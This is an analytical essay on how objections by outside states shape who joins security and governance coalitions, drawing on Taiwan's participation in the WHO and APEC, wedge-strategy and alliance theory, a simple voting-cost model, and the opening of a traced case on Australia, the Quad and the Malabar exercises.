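# How protests by outside states affect who belongs to security and governance coalitions

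## What an outside protest is and how coalitions choose members

In 2007 China's government protested to Australia, India, Japan and the United States, which were cooperating more closely through a new consultative group and a naval exercise called Malabar. After that year's exercise, Australia did not take part in Malabar again until 2020, and scholars still disagree about how much the protests contributed to its absence.

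An outside protest is an objection by a state outside a coalition to the membership or participation of a state or company that belongs to it or wants to join. A coalition is any group of states, sometimes including companies, that acts jointly on security or governance. Examples range from the participants in a week of naval drills to a treaty body with a permanent staff. The convener is the state or body that issues the invitations, and the candidate is the state or company whose participation draws the objection. Many outside protests arrive as a démarche, a formal diplomatic communication in which one government protests to another or asks it for an explanation. Governments often keep these notes confidential for years, and they also object through press briefings and private remarks, so the lack of a published démarche is weak evidence that nobody objected.

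### Who decides, and whom an outsider can press

A protest's chance of success depends a good deal on who decides membership. Coalitions admit participants in roughly four ways, and many combine them.

States usually join exercises and summits at a host's invitation. The obvious way for an outside state to object to a candidate is to press the host not to invite it, though it can also press the candidate to decline. The host can give way quietly, because withholding an invitation requires no vote and may leave no record.

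Other coalitions require unanimity. NATO's treaty, for example, lets members invite a new state only if all of them agree. An outside state that wants to keep a candidate out then needs to win over only one member. A larger coalition gives it more members to choose from, and it can look for the one that depends most on its trade or already has doubts about the candidate.

A majority vote makes it harder for an outside state to block a new member. The World Health Organization (WHO) admits states that are not members of the United Nations by a simple majority of its assembly, so a government that wants to block one has to get dozens of others to oppose it. Few states can do that, though a large power that lends to and trades with many countries sometimes can.

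Under open signature, any eligible state may join by accepting the text, as UN members can with the WHO's constitution. Nobody can refuse an eligible state, so a state that objects has to pressure the candidate itself or, earlier, the people who draft the eligibility clause. Many treaties are open only to members of the United Nations or its agencies, which excludes Taiwan without anyone having to object.

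Admission also does not guarantee full participation. A forum can admit a member by consensus but leave each year's invitations, entry permits and seating to the member hosting the meetings. Taiwan has faced this problem more often than most.

### Objections from inside: Taiwan at the World Health Assembly and APEC

An outside protest differs from an inside veto, which is the power of an existing member or host to block or limit another's participation under the coalition's own rules. The distinction matters when weighing evidence because an outsider has to get somebody inside to act on its behalf.

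China objects to Taiwan's participation both in groups it belongs to and in groups it doesn't. It has no seat in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a US-led economic grouping that Taiwan did not get into, or in Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Any influence it has on Taiwan's place in either therefore comes from outside protest. China is a member of the WHO and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), so it can object from inside.

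Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, but from 2009 to 2016 the organization's director-general invited it each year to observe the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the member states, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Ma Ying-jeou was Taiwan's president when these invitations were sent, and Beijing was willing to deal with his government. The last invitation came in May 2016, two weeks before Tsai Ing-wen succeeded him and only days before registration closed. It referred to the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The WHO did not invite Taiwan in 2017. Its officials explained that Taiwan's attendance had rested on an understanding between Beijing and Taipei that no longer existed. Taiwan's diplomatic allies then asked the assembly to take up the matter, but the assembly declined to put it on the agenda.

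China has one vote in the World Health Assembly and no formal veto. It could block Taiwan's attendance because the secretariat treated Beijing's consent as a condition of the invitation, and because enough members sided with Beijing when Taiwan's allies tried to go around the secretariat. Taiwan lost its seat after the government in Taipei changed and Beijing withdrew its consent. China cites a 1971 UN General Assembly resolution, which gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and a matching 1972 WHO resolution, but both were in force throughout the eight years in which Taiwan attended, so they cannot by themselves explain the change.

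APEC differs because Taiwan is a full member of this forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. It joined in 1991, again as "Chinese Taipei", by signing a memorandum whose meaning the two governments dispute. Taiwan's foreign ministry says the text never mentions a one-China principle and puts Taiwan on an equal footing with the other members, as Focus Taiwan's *Gov't says Taiwan a full APEC member, blasts TAO's 'one-China' remark* (2026) reported. The ministry also said that in the separate memorandum China signed, APEC only took note of Beijing's position and did not accept it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國大陸引一中原則處理台灣參與議題 台灣外交部嚴正抗議* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said in Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026) that Taiwan may attend as long as it follows the one-China principle, the memorandum and established practice. Taiwan's presidents have never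 attended the leaders' summits, and a former official or business figure goes in their place.

How much more than this China can take away depends partly on who hosts the summit. In 2001, when it was in Shanghai, China sent Taiwan an unsigned fax and refused its chosen envoy, the former vice president Li Yuan-zu, and Taiwan boycotted the summit, according to UA.News' *Taiwan protests to China over APEC summit invitation arrangements*, which relays an account from the Taipei Times. When Taiwan's economics minister, who was in Shanghai for the ministers' meeting, tried to raise the matter at a joint press conference, China's foreign minister stopped him from speaking and called it a waste of everyone's time (Taipei Times, 2001). China hosted the summit again in 2014, when Ma was in office and relations across the strait were much better, and a Chinese official carried the invitation to Taipei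 by hand.

A member can also obstruct when it isn't the host. Vietnam hosted the meetings in 2006, but a Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2006) that Chinese interference would keep Taiwan's foreign minister out of a session on North Korea's nuclear test. Morris Chang, chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, went to the leaders' summit as Taiwan's envoy.

The dispute over APEC 2026 began before China was confirmed as host. China and Taiwan opened talks in 2024, and one early subject was whether Taipei would agree to China hosting, a member of Taiwan's delegation told 三立新聞網's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026). Because APEC decides by consensus, Taiwan had some leverage as a member. China gave a written pledge about the delegates' safety and, according to Taipei, their equal participation. A year later, Taiwan's foreign minister complained that Beijing had "added a lot of conditions"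 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'*, 2025).

Taiwan's treatment at the APEC meetings that followed was uneven. In May 2026 its chief trade negotiator, Yang Jen-ni, spoke at the trade ministers' meeting in Suzhou behind a nameplate reading "Chinese Taipei". At two earlier officials' meetings, the organisers had seated her colleagues under T, between Singapore and Thailand, rather than beside China (世界新聞網, *楊珍妮順利赴中出席APEC會議 桌牌維持Chinese Taipei*, 2026). After returning from another meeting in September, the labour minister told reporters that nobody had "belittled" his delegation (The Straits Times, *Taiwan minister says he was not 'belittled' on rare trip to China*). That same month, China kept the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, out of a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou. A Taiwanese official said that Beijing had cited political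 reasons (Fakti.bg, *Taiwan reports cases of improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*). It remains unclear why one minister could attend and another could not.

Taipei then protested over its invitation to the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. An unnamed official complained that China had sent a letter that was not a formal invitation and did not use the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan also objected that the document had come by email. The complaint about email looks weaker after what delegation members told 聯合新聞網's *深圳APEC／各經濟體皆電郵邀請 我盼比照2014年但未如願* during the summit. As far as they could learn from other economies, China had emailed everyone's invitation, in the other cases through embassies in Beijing. Taiwan was therefore treated worse than in 2014, but in being invited by email it was perhaps treated no worse than the other economies in 2026.

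A week before the summit, Taiwan named Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as its envoy and asked China for a written guarantee of equal and safe participation, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026). The senior official who met Shih at the airport came from China's foreign ministry rather than its Taiwan Affairs Office. This suited Taipei, which wanted its attendance to count as APEC business rather than a cross-strait matter. The delegation had hoped for someone of ministerial rank but called the arrangement acceptable. Shih shook hands with Xi Jinping twice, and on his return on 19 November he said that Taiwan had taken part on an equal footing, as ABC Color's *Taiwán asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026) reported. The next day, a Taiwanese official told the press that Taiwan had held 17 rounds of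 talks with Beijing since 2024 and that more than 400 Taiwanese delegates had attended meetings in China over the year. But the official also said that China had treated Taiwan improperly several times, and that Taipei would not accept any of these instances as a precedent.

Most of this account comes from Taiwanese officials, who had reason to complain loudly while bargaining and to sound satisfied afterwards, with local elections days away. Members of the delegation denied that the elections played any part. Even so, it is fairly clear that China used its position as host to keep out one minister and withhold the courtesies of 2014, but let Taiwan into the summit. Chung reported in May, in *How Taiwan’s Apec attendance could test Beijing’s cross-strait pragmatism*, that analysts expected something similar. They thought both sides wanted to preserve a workable status quo in the forum and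 that Beijing was weighing its stance on Taiwan against its duties as host.

### A scale of results

An objection in cases like these can end in at least six ways, ranging from mild to severe, and Taiwan's history includes an example of each. Asking only whether the objection worked would miss these differences.

| Result | What happens to the candidate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | It takes part as planned | Suzhou trade ministers' meeting, May 2026 |
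| Delay | Its invitation or entry comes late | World Health Assembly invitation, 2016 |
| Partial participation | It gets a status below membership, or only some of the meetings | Observer seat at the World Health Assembly, 2009 to 2016; APEC foreign ministers' session, 2006 |
| Non-invitation | It wants to take part and no invitation comes | World Health Assembly, 2017 |
| Withdrawal by the candidate | It gives up a place that it had | APEC leaders' summit in Shanghai, 2001 |
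| Expulsion | The coalition removes it | United Nations, 1971 |

The table's order is rough. Withdrawal ranks above non-invitation because the candidate gives up something it already held, but the term can make the decision sound more voluntary than it was. Taiwan stayed away from Shanghai in 2001 only after the host had turned down its envoy. The 1971 vote, the most severe result in the table, is unusual because the People's Republic had no seat in the United Nations at the time, so Albania and other members pressed its claim.

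Partial participation is the hardest result to interpret. The candidate usually becomes an observer, a guest or a party to a parallel agreement, and whether this is a gain or a loss depends on the status it would otherwise have had. Taiwan's observer seat in 2009 was a gain because it otherwise had no status, but the same seat would be a demotion for a full member. A convener that wants to placate a protesting state without losing the candidate may well choose partial participation, which lets both governments claim success.

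### Four questions for judging a case

A case's position on the scale describes what happened to the candidate but does not show whether the objection caused it. Four questions help in judging whether it did.

1. Did the objection come before the decision?
2. Did the deciders know of it?
3. Did they act or speak as if it mattered?
4. Does a rival explanation fit as well?

Timing is the easiest to check, because a protest made after a decision cannot have caused it. However, a convener may leave a candidate out because it expects a protest, which is called anticipatory exclusion. The expected protest may never come, so the evidence has to come from what the convener's officials wrote down about their expectations.

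It can be hard to show that the people who choose a coalition's members knew about a protest. A démarche goes to a foreign ministry, but a defence minister, a cabinet or an international secretariat may make the decision. Without evidence that the message reached them, the case that the protest influenced their choice is incomplete.

What participants say and do must be interpreted carefully, because everyone involved has a motive to misrepresent what happened. A government that gave in to foreign pressure seldom gains by admitting it. The state that protested may want credit, and a candidate that failed for more ordinary reasons may prefer to blame a powerful enemy. Statements against the speaker's own interest therefore deserve the most weight, and records from the time deserve more weight than memoirs.

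Most claims that an outside protest kept a candidate out are hard to establish because elections, money, doubts about the candidate and disagreement over the coalition's purpose can all have the same result. The best test is a comparison in which the objection changes but the other possible cause does not. The World Health Assembly comes close to this. The resolutions stayed the same, but Beijing withdrew its consent and the invitations to Taiwan stopped, and WHO officials cited the lack of a cross-strait understanding as the reason. The case for Chinese influence is strong on all four questions.

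Taiwan's losses at APEC and the World Health Assembly are cases of influence from inside, since China belongs to both. When a host turns away a minister, as China did in Guangzhou, the same government objects and decides, so there is no need to ask whether the decider knew of the objection in time. An outside protest involves two governments, and someone has to show that one government's protest affected the other's decision. Taiwan's losses are therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants, but they give little reason to expect that conveners of groups China doesn't belong to will do as it asks.

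## Theory: why partners give way or hold firm

An outside state has no vote on a candidate's admission, so it has to change what admission is worth to a voting member or to the candidate. Most of the theory about how states do this comes from the study of alliances. In a wedge strategy, a state uses threats or rewards to try to stop rivals from combining, or to split them once they have. Scholars call this state the "divider" and the state it hopes to influence the "target". A protest over membership can be part of a wedge strategy, although governments sometimes protest just to put an objection on record.

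In *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022) rank persuading a target to change sides among the most ambitious aims of a state trying to divide partners. Such a state may aim only to make the target neutral, split the partners over a single issue or prevent a new partnership. By this standard, keeping one candidate out of an exercise or a pact is a modest aim.

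### Rewards and threats

In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford (2011) argued that the wedge strategies likely to have significant effects use selective accommodation, which means offering concessions to one partner but not the others. A state on the defensive can use it to keep a lesser rival from joining its main enemy, and an expansionist state can use it to break up a group that would otherwise block it. The target only has to stay out of the way and leave the resistance to others, without becoming the divider's friend.

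Crawford prefers rewards to threats because threats tend to give a government more reason to fear the divider, and so to stay close to its partners. Wallsh and colleagues, who summarise his argument, give two conditions that improve a divider's odds. The divider should ask for little, since staying neutral is easier for a target than deserting an ally, and it should encourage the target to keep to its present course. Britain's policy toward Spain in 1940 met both conditions. Britain and the United States offered economic help to the cash-strapped Spanish government in return for its staying out of the war. Spain stayed out, which probably kept German forces from taking Gibraltar.

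The target also has to believe the offer. In *The Power to Divide*, eight studies of diplomacy around the two world wars, Crawford (2022) found that dividers do best when they can credibly accommodate their enemies' allies, and that a divider's own allies can hinder this. Crawford also described "reward power" in a panel discussion summarised in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee 2022). A divider has this power if it can outbid its adversary on the issues the target cares about most. It also helps if the divider can deliver reasonably soon and without anyone else's agreement.

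Egypt in the 1970s shows why reward power is relative. Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had taken in 1967. The Soviet Union could supply weapons, but the United States could press Israel to withdraw, and Egypt moved to the American side. Germany likewise won Soviet neutrality in 1939 with territory in eastern Europe. But accommodation can fail. Britain courted Italy in the late 1930s, the other case in Crawford's article, and Italy still entered the war on Germany's side.

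Yasuhiro Izumikawa's 2013 article *To Coerce or Reward?* disputes the claim that threats work less well than rewards. He agrees that states trying to split an alliance usually prefer rewards. He argues that they turn to coercion when a target's close alignment with their main enemy poses a grave threat and they can't offer enough rewards to break it up. His evidence comes from US policy toward the alliance between China and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration kept up its economic embargo on China, and Beijing turned to Moscow for support when the Soviet Union was struggling to meet demand at home. This caused friction that contributed to their later split. On this reading, pressure worked by making China need more Soviet economic support, rather than by frightening it into neutrality.

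Wallsh and colleagues compared nine attempts to split allies, six of them recent Chinese or Russian efforts against US alliances. They counted two clear successes, Russia's with Turkey and the United States' with Egypt. Both relied on rewards, though in Egypt's case a period of pressure came first. Four attempts used only coercion or subversion (interference in the target's domestic politics). All four failed, and in three the target moved closer to its partner.

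That pattern fits Crawford's argument but doesn't prove it, because there are only nine cases, the researchers chose them, and Crawford advised them on the project. Also, if Izumikawa is right, dividers threaten mainly when they have nothing good enough to offer. They would then be using threats in the harder cases, so a poor record for threats wouldn't show that rewards would have done better in those cases.

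Two dissertations support Izumikawa's view of how dividers choose. *Why China coerces Asia Pacific secondary states* concludes that China coerces a smaller state when inducements have failed and the state's conduct significantly weakens China's military position relative to the United States. In *Accommodation or Coercion*, the choice depends on the divider's leverage over the target and on how closely the target cooperates with the adversary on security. Both mainly address why states coerce and leave open how often coercion succeeds.

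The two theories are easier to combine for protests over membership than the dispute suggests. Crawford's conditions imply that an objector should be able to keep a candidate out more easily than it can get a member expelled, because the partners can exclude a candidate by doing nothing. Izumikawa's account implies that the objector will resort to threats when the candidate would add a lot to the coalition and the objector has little to offer the partners in exchange.

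### Entrapment and abandonment

A partner may also want to leave a candidate out because it fears being drawn into quarrels it doesn't want. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, analysed this danger, which he called entrapment, together with the danger of being abandoned by one's allies. He credited both concepts to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum. Measures against one danger tend to increase the other, since a government that backs an ally firmly may encourage it to take risks, but may lose the ally if it holds back.

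Snyder linked this choice to the choice between firmness and conciliation toward an adversary. Conciliation can calm an opponent that is content with what it has, but an expansionist opponent may take it as weakness and push harder. Governments have to choose without being sure which kind they face. When an outside state objects to a candidate, the partners make both choices at once. Admitting the candidate supports it and shows firmness toward the objector. Leaving it out conciliates the objector, but the candidate and any partner that expects to be the next target may conclude that the others will desert them under pressure.

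Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, had this problem. According to Snyder, Grey realised that Britain's tightening relationship with France and Russia was provoking Germany. But he could do little about it, because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to conciliate Germany. Snyder thought such dilemmas were more severe when there were several great powers than when there were two superpowers and their allies.

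Weaker allies often fear abandonment more, because they have fewer alternatives, but a stronger ally's confrontation with an adversary can make them fear entrapment too. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, studied how South Korea handled three crises between the United States and North Korea. They argue that a weaker ally in this position tries to restrain its protector through private consultation, seeks support from other countries and offers the adversary inducements to negotiate, while taking care to show that it remains loyal. They also mention cases of limited participation, such as Japan's decision to pay toward the 1991 Gulf War but not send combat forces. Partial participation for a candidate would be a similar compromise. The comparison is uncertain, though, because war was a real danger in the crises they studied, and few disputes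 over an invitation carry a comparable risk.

Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* finds no case in which a US commitment emboldened a partner to act aggressively and the United States then fought a war on its behalf. It does find that looser forms of entanglement contributed to US involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. In those cases the United States wanted to protect its reputation for keeping commitments, or had come to treat an ally's interests as its own.

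In *How to entrap your protector*, Onea (2024) argues that the Ottoman Empire deliberately drew Britain into the Crimean War after 1853, and that entrapment is more likely to succeed in informal arrangements, where nobody has specified where the commitment ends. Sceptics, in Onea's view, have concentrated too much on formal alliances, where a stronger state can write escape clauses into the treaty. One historical case can show only that entrapment is possible, not how common it is. Still, naval exercises and consultative groups are also informal. If a candidate later asks for help, a partner may have no treaty clause that limits its commitment, so it may prefer to keep its distance from the start. Even if entrapment is rare, fear of it can affect who is invited.

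### Routes from a protest to an exclusion

The most direct way for an objector to sway a partner is to announce or hint at a penalty, such as a restriction on imports. The partner estimates the likely damage and compares it with what the candidate would add to the coalition. If the damage looks larger, the partner votes against the candidate or asks the convener to withhold the invitation. The attempt can fail if the partner doesn't believe the threat, if its friends agree to cover the loss, or if somebody else makes the decision. Internal estimates of trade losses made before the decision would be good evidence that a government reasoned this way.

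An objector can instead promise a partner something it wants if the candidate stays out. The partner then weighs that promise against what the coalition can provide. Neither side can be sure that the other will keep its word. The partner may take the reward and admit the candidate a year later, or the objector may withhold the reward once membership is settled. *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024) discusses the related risk that a state given aid to draw it away from an alliance will use the aid to strengthen that alliance. The donor can reduce this risk by waiting until the recipient has fallen out with its patron. In data for 1960 to 2010, major powers gave more aid to a rival's ally when the ally's political positions had moved away from its patron's. This finding is consistent with the theory but does not establish what the donors intended, because the study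 assumes that such aid is at least partly an attempt to divide.

Fear of entrapment can lead partners to exclude a candidate even when no one has threatened them. The protest reminds them that the candidate has a dispute with a powerful state, and they ask whether joint activity would commit them to the candidate's side. If they can't find a satisfactory way to limit that commitment, they leave the candidate out. Asking what a partner would have done if the objector had promised not to retaliate can separate this fear from fear of punishment. A partner worried about its exports would probably have accepted the candidate, but one worried about entrapment would still have had doubts.

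Sometimes a partner needs the objector's help on another matter, perhaps a vote at the United Nations or influence over a third country. It expects the objector to be less cooperative if the candidate is admitted, so it postpones the decision. US caution in 2006 about a four-way grouping with Australia, India and Japan may be an example. The objector may never mention the connection, so this motive is hard to document. But if this explanation is right, the partner should become more willing to admit the candidate once it no longer needs the help, even if the objector is as hostile as before.

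Anticipatory exclusion can happen without a new protest, because officials remember how the objector reacted to an earlier invitation or have seen it punish another government. The objector then gets what it wants without having to retaliate. Treisman (2004) describes similar behavior in *Rational Appeasement* and calls it anticipatory appeasement. In one of his models, a central government avoids conflict by demanding less from those who would lose little by fighting. For coalitions, this suggests that conveners will be most careful about candidates whose opponents would lose little by retaliating.

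An exclusivity demand puts pressure on the candidate by requiring it to give up one coalition in order to join or stay in another. Suppose a candidate gains 10 from one group and 7 from a second. It would like to belong to both, but if the leader of the second group makes it choose, it stays in the first and gives up the 7. The demand works only if the group making it is worth more to the candidate than the other group. If the demand fails, the group that made it loses a member. US policy toward Egypt had an element of this kind of demand. Henry Kissinger opposed concessions to Cairo as long as the Egyptian leadership relied on anti-Western rhetoric and Soviet combat troops. Egypt eventually changed its allegiance, in large part because Washington was better placed than Moscow to help it recover the Sinai.

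Several of these routes can operate together. A partner with a large export trade may also worry about entrapment and want the objector's vote at the United Nations. Even its own officials may not know which consideration was decisive.

### A worked example

The outcome depends heavily on who bears the losses an objector imposes and who decides on admission. Suppose three partners are considering a candidate whose admission is worth 10 to each of them, while exclusion is worth 0. The objector can impose expected losses totaling 12. If it spreads them evenly, each partner loses 4 but still has a net gain of 6 from admission, so all three vote to admit.

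If the objector imposes the whole cost on one partner, that partner would end up at minus 2 with the candidate in the coalition, so it prefers exclusion. The other two would still gain 10 each. A coalition that requires unanimity therefore leaves the candidate out, while one that decides by majority admits it.

Crawford noted, in the panel discussion that Lee summarised, that even a very weak member can give a rival this kind of opening in NATO. In the example, the objector needs to impose a cost above 10 to stop admission under unanimity. Under majority rule it has to turn two partners against admission, so the total cost must exceed 20. If one of the three partners is a host that decides the guest list alone, a cost just over 10 is again enough, but the objector has to impose it on the host and can't choose a weaker partner.

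Majority rule doesn't protect an outvoted partner if the objector punishes it because the candidate joined. That partner ends up at minus 2 despite voting no, and it may leave the coalition. If the objector punishes only those who vote yes, the partner can vote no, avoid the penalty and still gain 10 when the others admit the candidate. The other two then have reason to question whether they should risk voting yes.

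The other partners can also restore admission under unanimity by compensating the partner under pressure. That partner loses 2 if the candidate is admitted, so any transfer above 2 leaves it better off with the candidate. If the objector also offers it a reward of 3 for blocking admission, the transfer must exceed 5, because the partner would give up the reward as well as losing 2.

| Situation | Pressed partner if the candidate joins | Pressed partner if it blocks | Each other partner if the candidate joins | Result under unanimity |
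|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cost of 12, spread evenly | 6 | 0 | 6 | Admission |
| Cost of 12, all on one partner | −2 | 0 | 10 | Exclusion |
| Same cost, transfer of 3 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 | Admission |
| Same cost, transfer of 3, reward of 3 for blocking | 1 | 3 | 8.5 | Exclusion |
| Same cost, transfer of 6, reward of 3 for blocking | 4 | 3 | 7 | Admission |

The table assumes that the other two partners split the transfer. Each would pay up to 10 before preferring to do without the candidate, so together they can raise 20. An objector that threatens a cost of 12 would therefore need to offer the pressed partner at least 18 to be sure of winning. In practice it could probably win with a much smaller offer, because each of the two would like the other to pay, and the pressed partner may doubt that either will still be helping in the third year of trade restrictions.

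Economists have studied more general versions of this problem, in which a coalition affects people who don't belong to it. In Francis Bloch's 1996 model, one player proposes a coalition and the prospective members answer in turn. The coalition forms if they all accept. Otherwise, the player who refused makes the next proposal. Bloch fixed the division of the gains in advance, but Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra's 1999 model lets the players bargain over it too, so a coalition can offer a reluctant member a larger share.

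In the worked example, if the partners can't change the division, the objector only has to make admission worse by 10 for one of them. If they can pay one another freely, it has to overcome the 30 that admission is worth to all three together. Compensation therefore removes much of the advantage of targeting the weakest partner. The example is much simpler than either model. It takes the three partners and the objector's hostility as given, whereas Bloch, Ray and Vohra wanted to explain which groups form when each group's payoff depends on how everyone else has combined.

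States have made such payments before, though not always to the partner under pressure. France, Germany's target in the Moroccan crisis of 1905 and 1906, made side payments to Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain to secure their support, and the international conference that followed largely took France's side. Wallsh and colleagues recommend that the United States help its allies become less vulnerable to coercion, which would amount to compensating them in advance.

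The example leaves out the harm to the objector itself. A country that blocks imports hurts its own buyers, and once the candidate has joined, punishing a partner won't reverse the decision. Suppose the punishment would leave the objector 5 worse off. It has no reason to accept that loss unless it expects the punishment to discourage later admissions. Threats should therefore be more believable from a state that expects to have many similar disputes.

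The model also leaves out bluffing, because the expected cost of 12 already includes the partner's guess about whether the threat is real. It could represent a 30 per cent chance of losing 40. If the chance were put at 25 per cent, the expected cost would be 10 and the partner would be indifferent; below that, it would vote to admit. Good intelligence about the objector's intentions can therefore win the partner's vote, as a transfer can, at less cost to the other partners.

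The last omission is that protests can recur. Suppose another candidate, again worth 10, will apply next year. The pressed partner can defy the objector now and get minus 2. If its defiance persuades the objector to keep quiet the second time, it gains 10. If not, it gives way and gets 0. Holding firm is then worth the loss if the chance of discouraging the objector is better than one in five. By this calculation, a partner that cares only about the present decision will give way too readily, while one that overestimates its power to discourage protests will hold firm too often.

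### Whether yielding invites more protests

The usual argument against yielding is that it shows other governments that pressure works. Treisman traces this argument to Thucydides and Machiavelli and then formalizes it. In his first model, two outsiders decide in turn whether to pay a central government an amount *t* or challenge it. Fighting costs each side *k*. A strong government that fights recovers *t*, while a weak one recovers nothing. Only the government knows whether it is strong or weak.

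A weak government that fights the first challenger loses *k*, but the second outsider may then think the government is strong and pay *t* without a struggle. If *t* is larger than *k*, a weak government can therefore gain by pretending to be strong. Conceding to the first challenger would reveal its weakness and bring on the second challenge. In the model, the second outsider should pay if it thinks the probability that the government is strong is at least *t*/(*t* + *k*), which is 60 per cent when *t* is 6 and *k* is 4.

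Treisman's main contribution is to account for governments' limited resources. A government that fights one challenger may be left too weak to deter a second, which attacks as a result. Conceding to the first keeps enough in reserve to deter the second. He finds that if the government can't control the stakes, fighting is self-defeating when they are either high or low. If it can control them, fighting is self-defeating when it uses a lot of the government's resources. Conceding needn't damage the government's reputation either, because if even strong governments would concede in the same circumstances, a concession isn't evidence of weakness.

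He illustrates the argument with the British Empire, where selective concessions apparently slowed the break-up, and with Spain under Philip IV, which hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation. These examples don't test the model. He also notes that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that other governments judge a state irresolute when it backs down from a challenge.

This suggests that a coalition partner that yields is most likely to invite more protests when other candidates are waiting, the objector can protest easily, and the partner clearly could have resisted without serious harm. Yielding makes more sense for a government that has several disputes to manage and could exhaust its resources on one of them. For example, a small exporting country might reasonably agree to leave one candidate out of a naval exercise to save its resources for a dispute over its own territory.

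The same objector may return with another demand. Treisman argues that conceding can still be rational when a challenger's long-run aims are unlimited, as long as each demand is limited, because conceding delays the conflict and saves resources. An objector that asks the partners to exclude one candidate at a time fits that description fairly well. But the argument depends on the partners' position not weakening in the meantime, and a coalition that keeps losing useful candidates may be less able to resist later.

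### When a protest brings partners closer

Pressure can also strengthen the partnership it was meant to weaken. Wallsh and colleagues call this blowback and describe two cases in which the state trying to split the partners at first had reason to expect success.

In April 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes over Egypt and Morocco. Germany's emperor saw the agreement as a way to isolate his country and tried to show France that Britain wouldn't help it. In March 1905 he landed at Tangier and declared his respect for Moroccan independence. The pressure worked at first. Britain was reluctant to risk a conflict over Morocco, and the French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister, assured Berlin that nothing would change in Morocco and offered to negotiate. Germany rejected the offer and insisted on an international conference while also trying to improve its relations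 with Russia, and Britain became alarmed. The conference at Algeciras in 1906 favoured France, whose entente with Britain was stronger than before.

Germany might have succeeded if it had accepted France's concession. By asking for more, it gave Britain and France reason to think that its aims went well beyond Morocco. The case fits Crawford's advice to dividers to ask for little, and it suggests that coalition members are more likely to draw closer when they see a protest over one candidate as part of a wider campaign against them.

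In 1954 China's leaders wanted to prevent a defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan. In September they began shelling Jinmen, an island near the mainland that Taiwan's government held, partly to show Washington that such a commitment could entrap it in a war. President Eisenhower's administration didn't want a war with China and had hesitated over the treaty. But the shelling made it worry more that abandoning Taiwan would lead other countries to doubt American promises, and it concluded the treaty. After another Chinese campaign, Congress authorised the use of force in various contingencies around Taiwan.

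A partner is more likely to react this way if it has a strong ally to turn to, or has commitments elsewhere that depend on its credibility. Without either, it may give way even if it feels just as threatened. Survey experiments have tested a different version of backlash, in which foreign pressure hardens public opinion in the target country.

The same pressure may also affect members of a coalition in opposite ways. The United States moved closer to Taiwan during the 1954–55 crisis, while Australia, Canada and New Zealand worried that it would draw them into a war. Peh and colleagues recount that all three pressed Washington to make Taiwan's government withdraw from the disputed offshore islands.

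## A traced case: Australia, the Malabar exercises and the Quad

Later accounts of China's protests in 2007 often confuse the Quad with Malabar. The Quad was then little more than a plan for regular talks among Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Malabar was an exercise that India and the United States sometimes opened to other navies. Australia was out of both by 2008, but it had turned down the talks, whereas India had stopped inviting it to the exercise. The talks resumed in 2017, and Australia returned to Malabar in 2020.

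| Period | Quad meetings | Countries in Malabar |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | None yet | India, Japan and the United States |
| May to September 2007 | One, among officials | The same three, with Australia and Singapore |
| 2008 to 2014 | None | India and the United States, with Japan in some years |
| 2015 to 2019 | Officials from November 2017, foreign ministers from 2019 | India, Japan and the United States |
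| 2020 to 2026 | Foreign ministers, and leaders from March 2021 | All four Quad countries |

In the common account, each of these events led to the next. China protested to all four governments, and Australia felt the most pressure because it depended so heavily on Chinese trade. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives this account and adds that Kevin Rudd's new government withdrew "unilaterally" in February 2008. At the time, the South China Morning Post's *Sunshine diplomacy for China and Australia* credited China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, with obtaining the withdrawal during a visit to Canberra.

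There are two versions of why India did what it did next. Either China had frightened India too, or India was punishing Australia for leaving. Rudd (2021), in *Who killed the Quad?*, attributes the second version to Alexander Downer, foreign minister under Rudd's predecessor, John Howard.

### The protests and the exercise

The four countries had coordinated relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, and Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, wanted to build on this. Rudd recalled in his 2019 article *The Convenient Rewriting of the History of the 'Quad'* that Abe's proposal could have meant anything from an exchange of views among officials to a mutual defence pact. Outsiders could already see India being drawn in. On 1 May 2007, American and Japanese ministers mentioned India in their joint security statement for the first time (Varadarajan 2007).

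Later that month, one official from each country attended a meeting in Manila. *The Rise, Fall, and Rebirth of the 'Quad'* (Madan, 2017) describes it as the group's first. China sent a démarche to each of the four governments. The Lowy article dates these notes to June, while a second Lowy Institute article (2017) links them to the announcement of the talks in May. The second article also says that Chinese officials regarded April's Malabar exercise as hostile but made no formal protest. If that is right, China's first formal objection was to the talks rather than the exercise.

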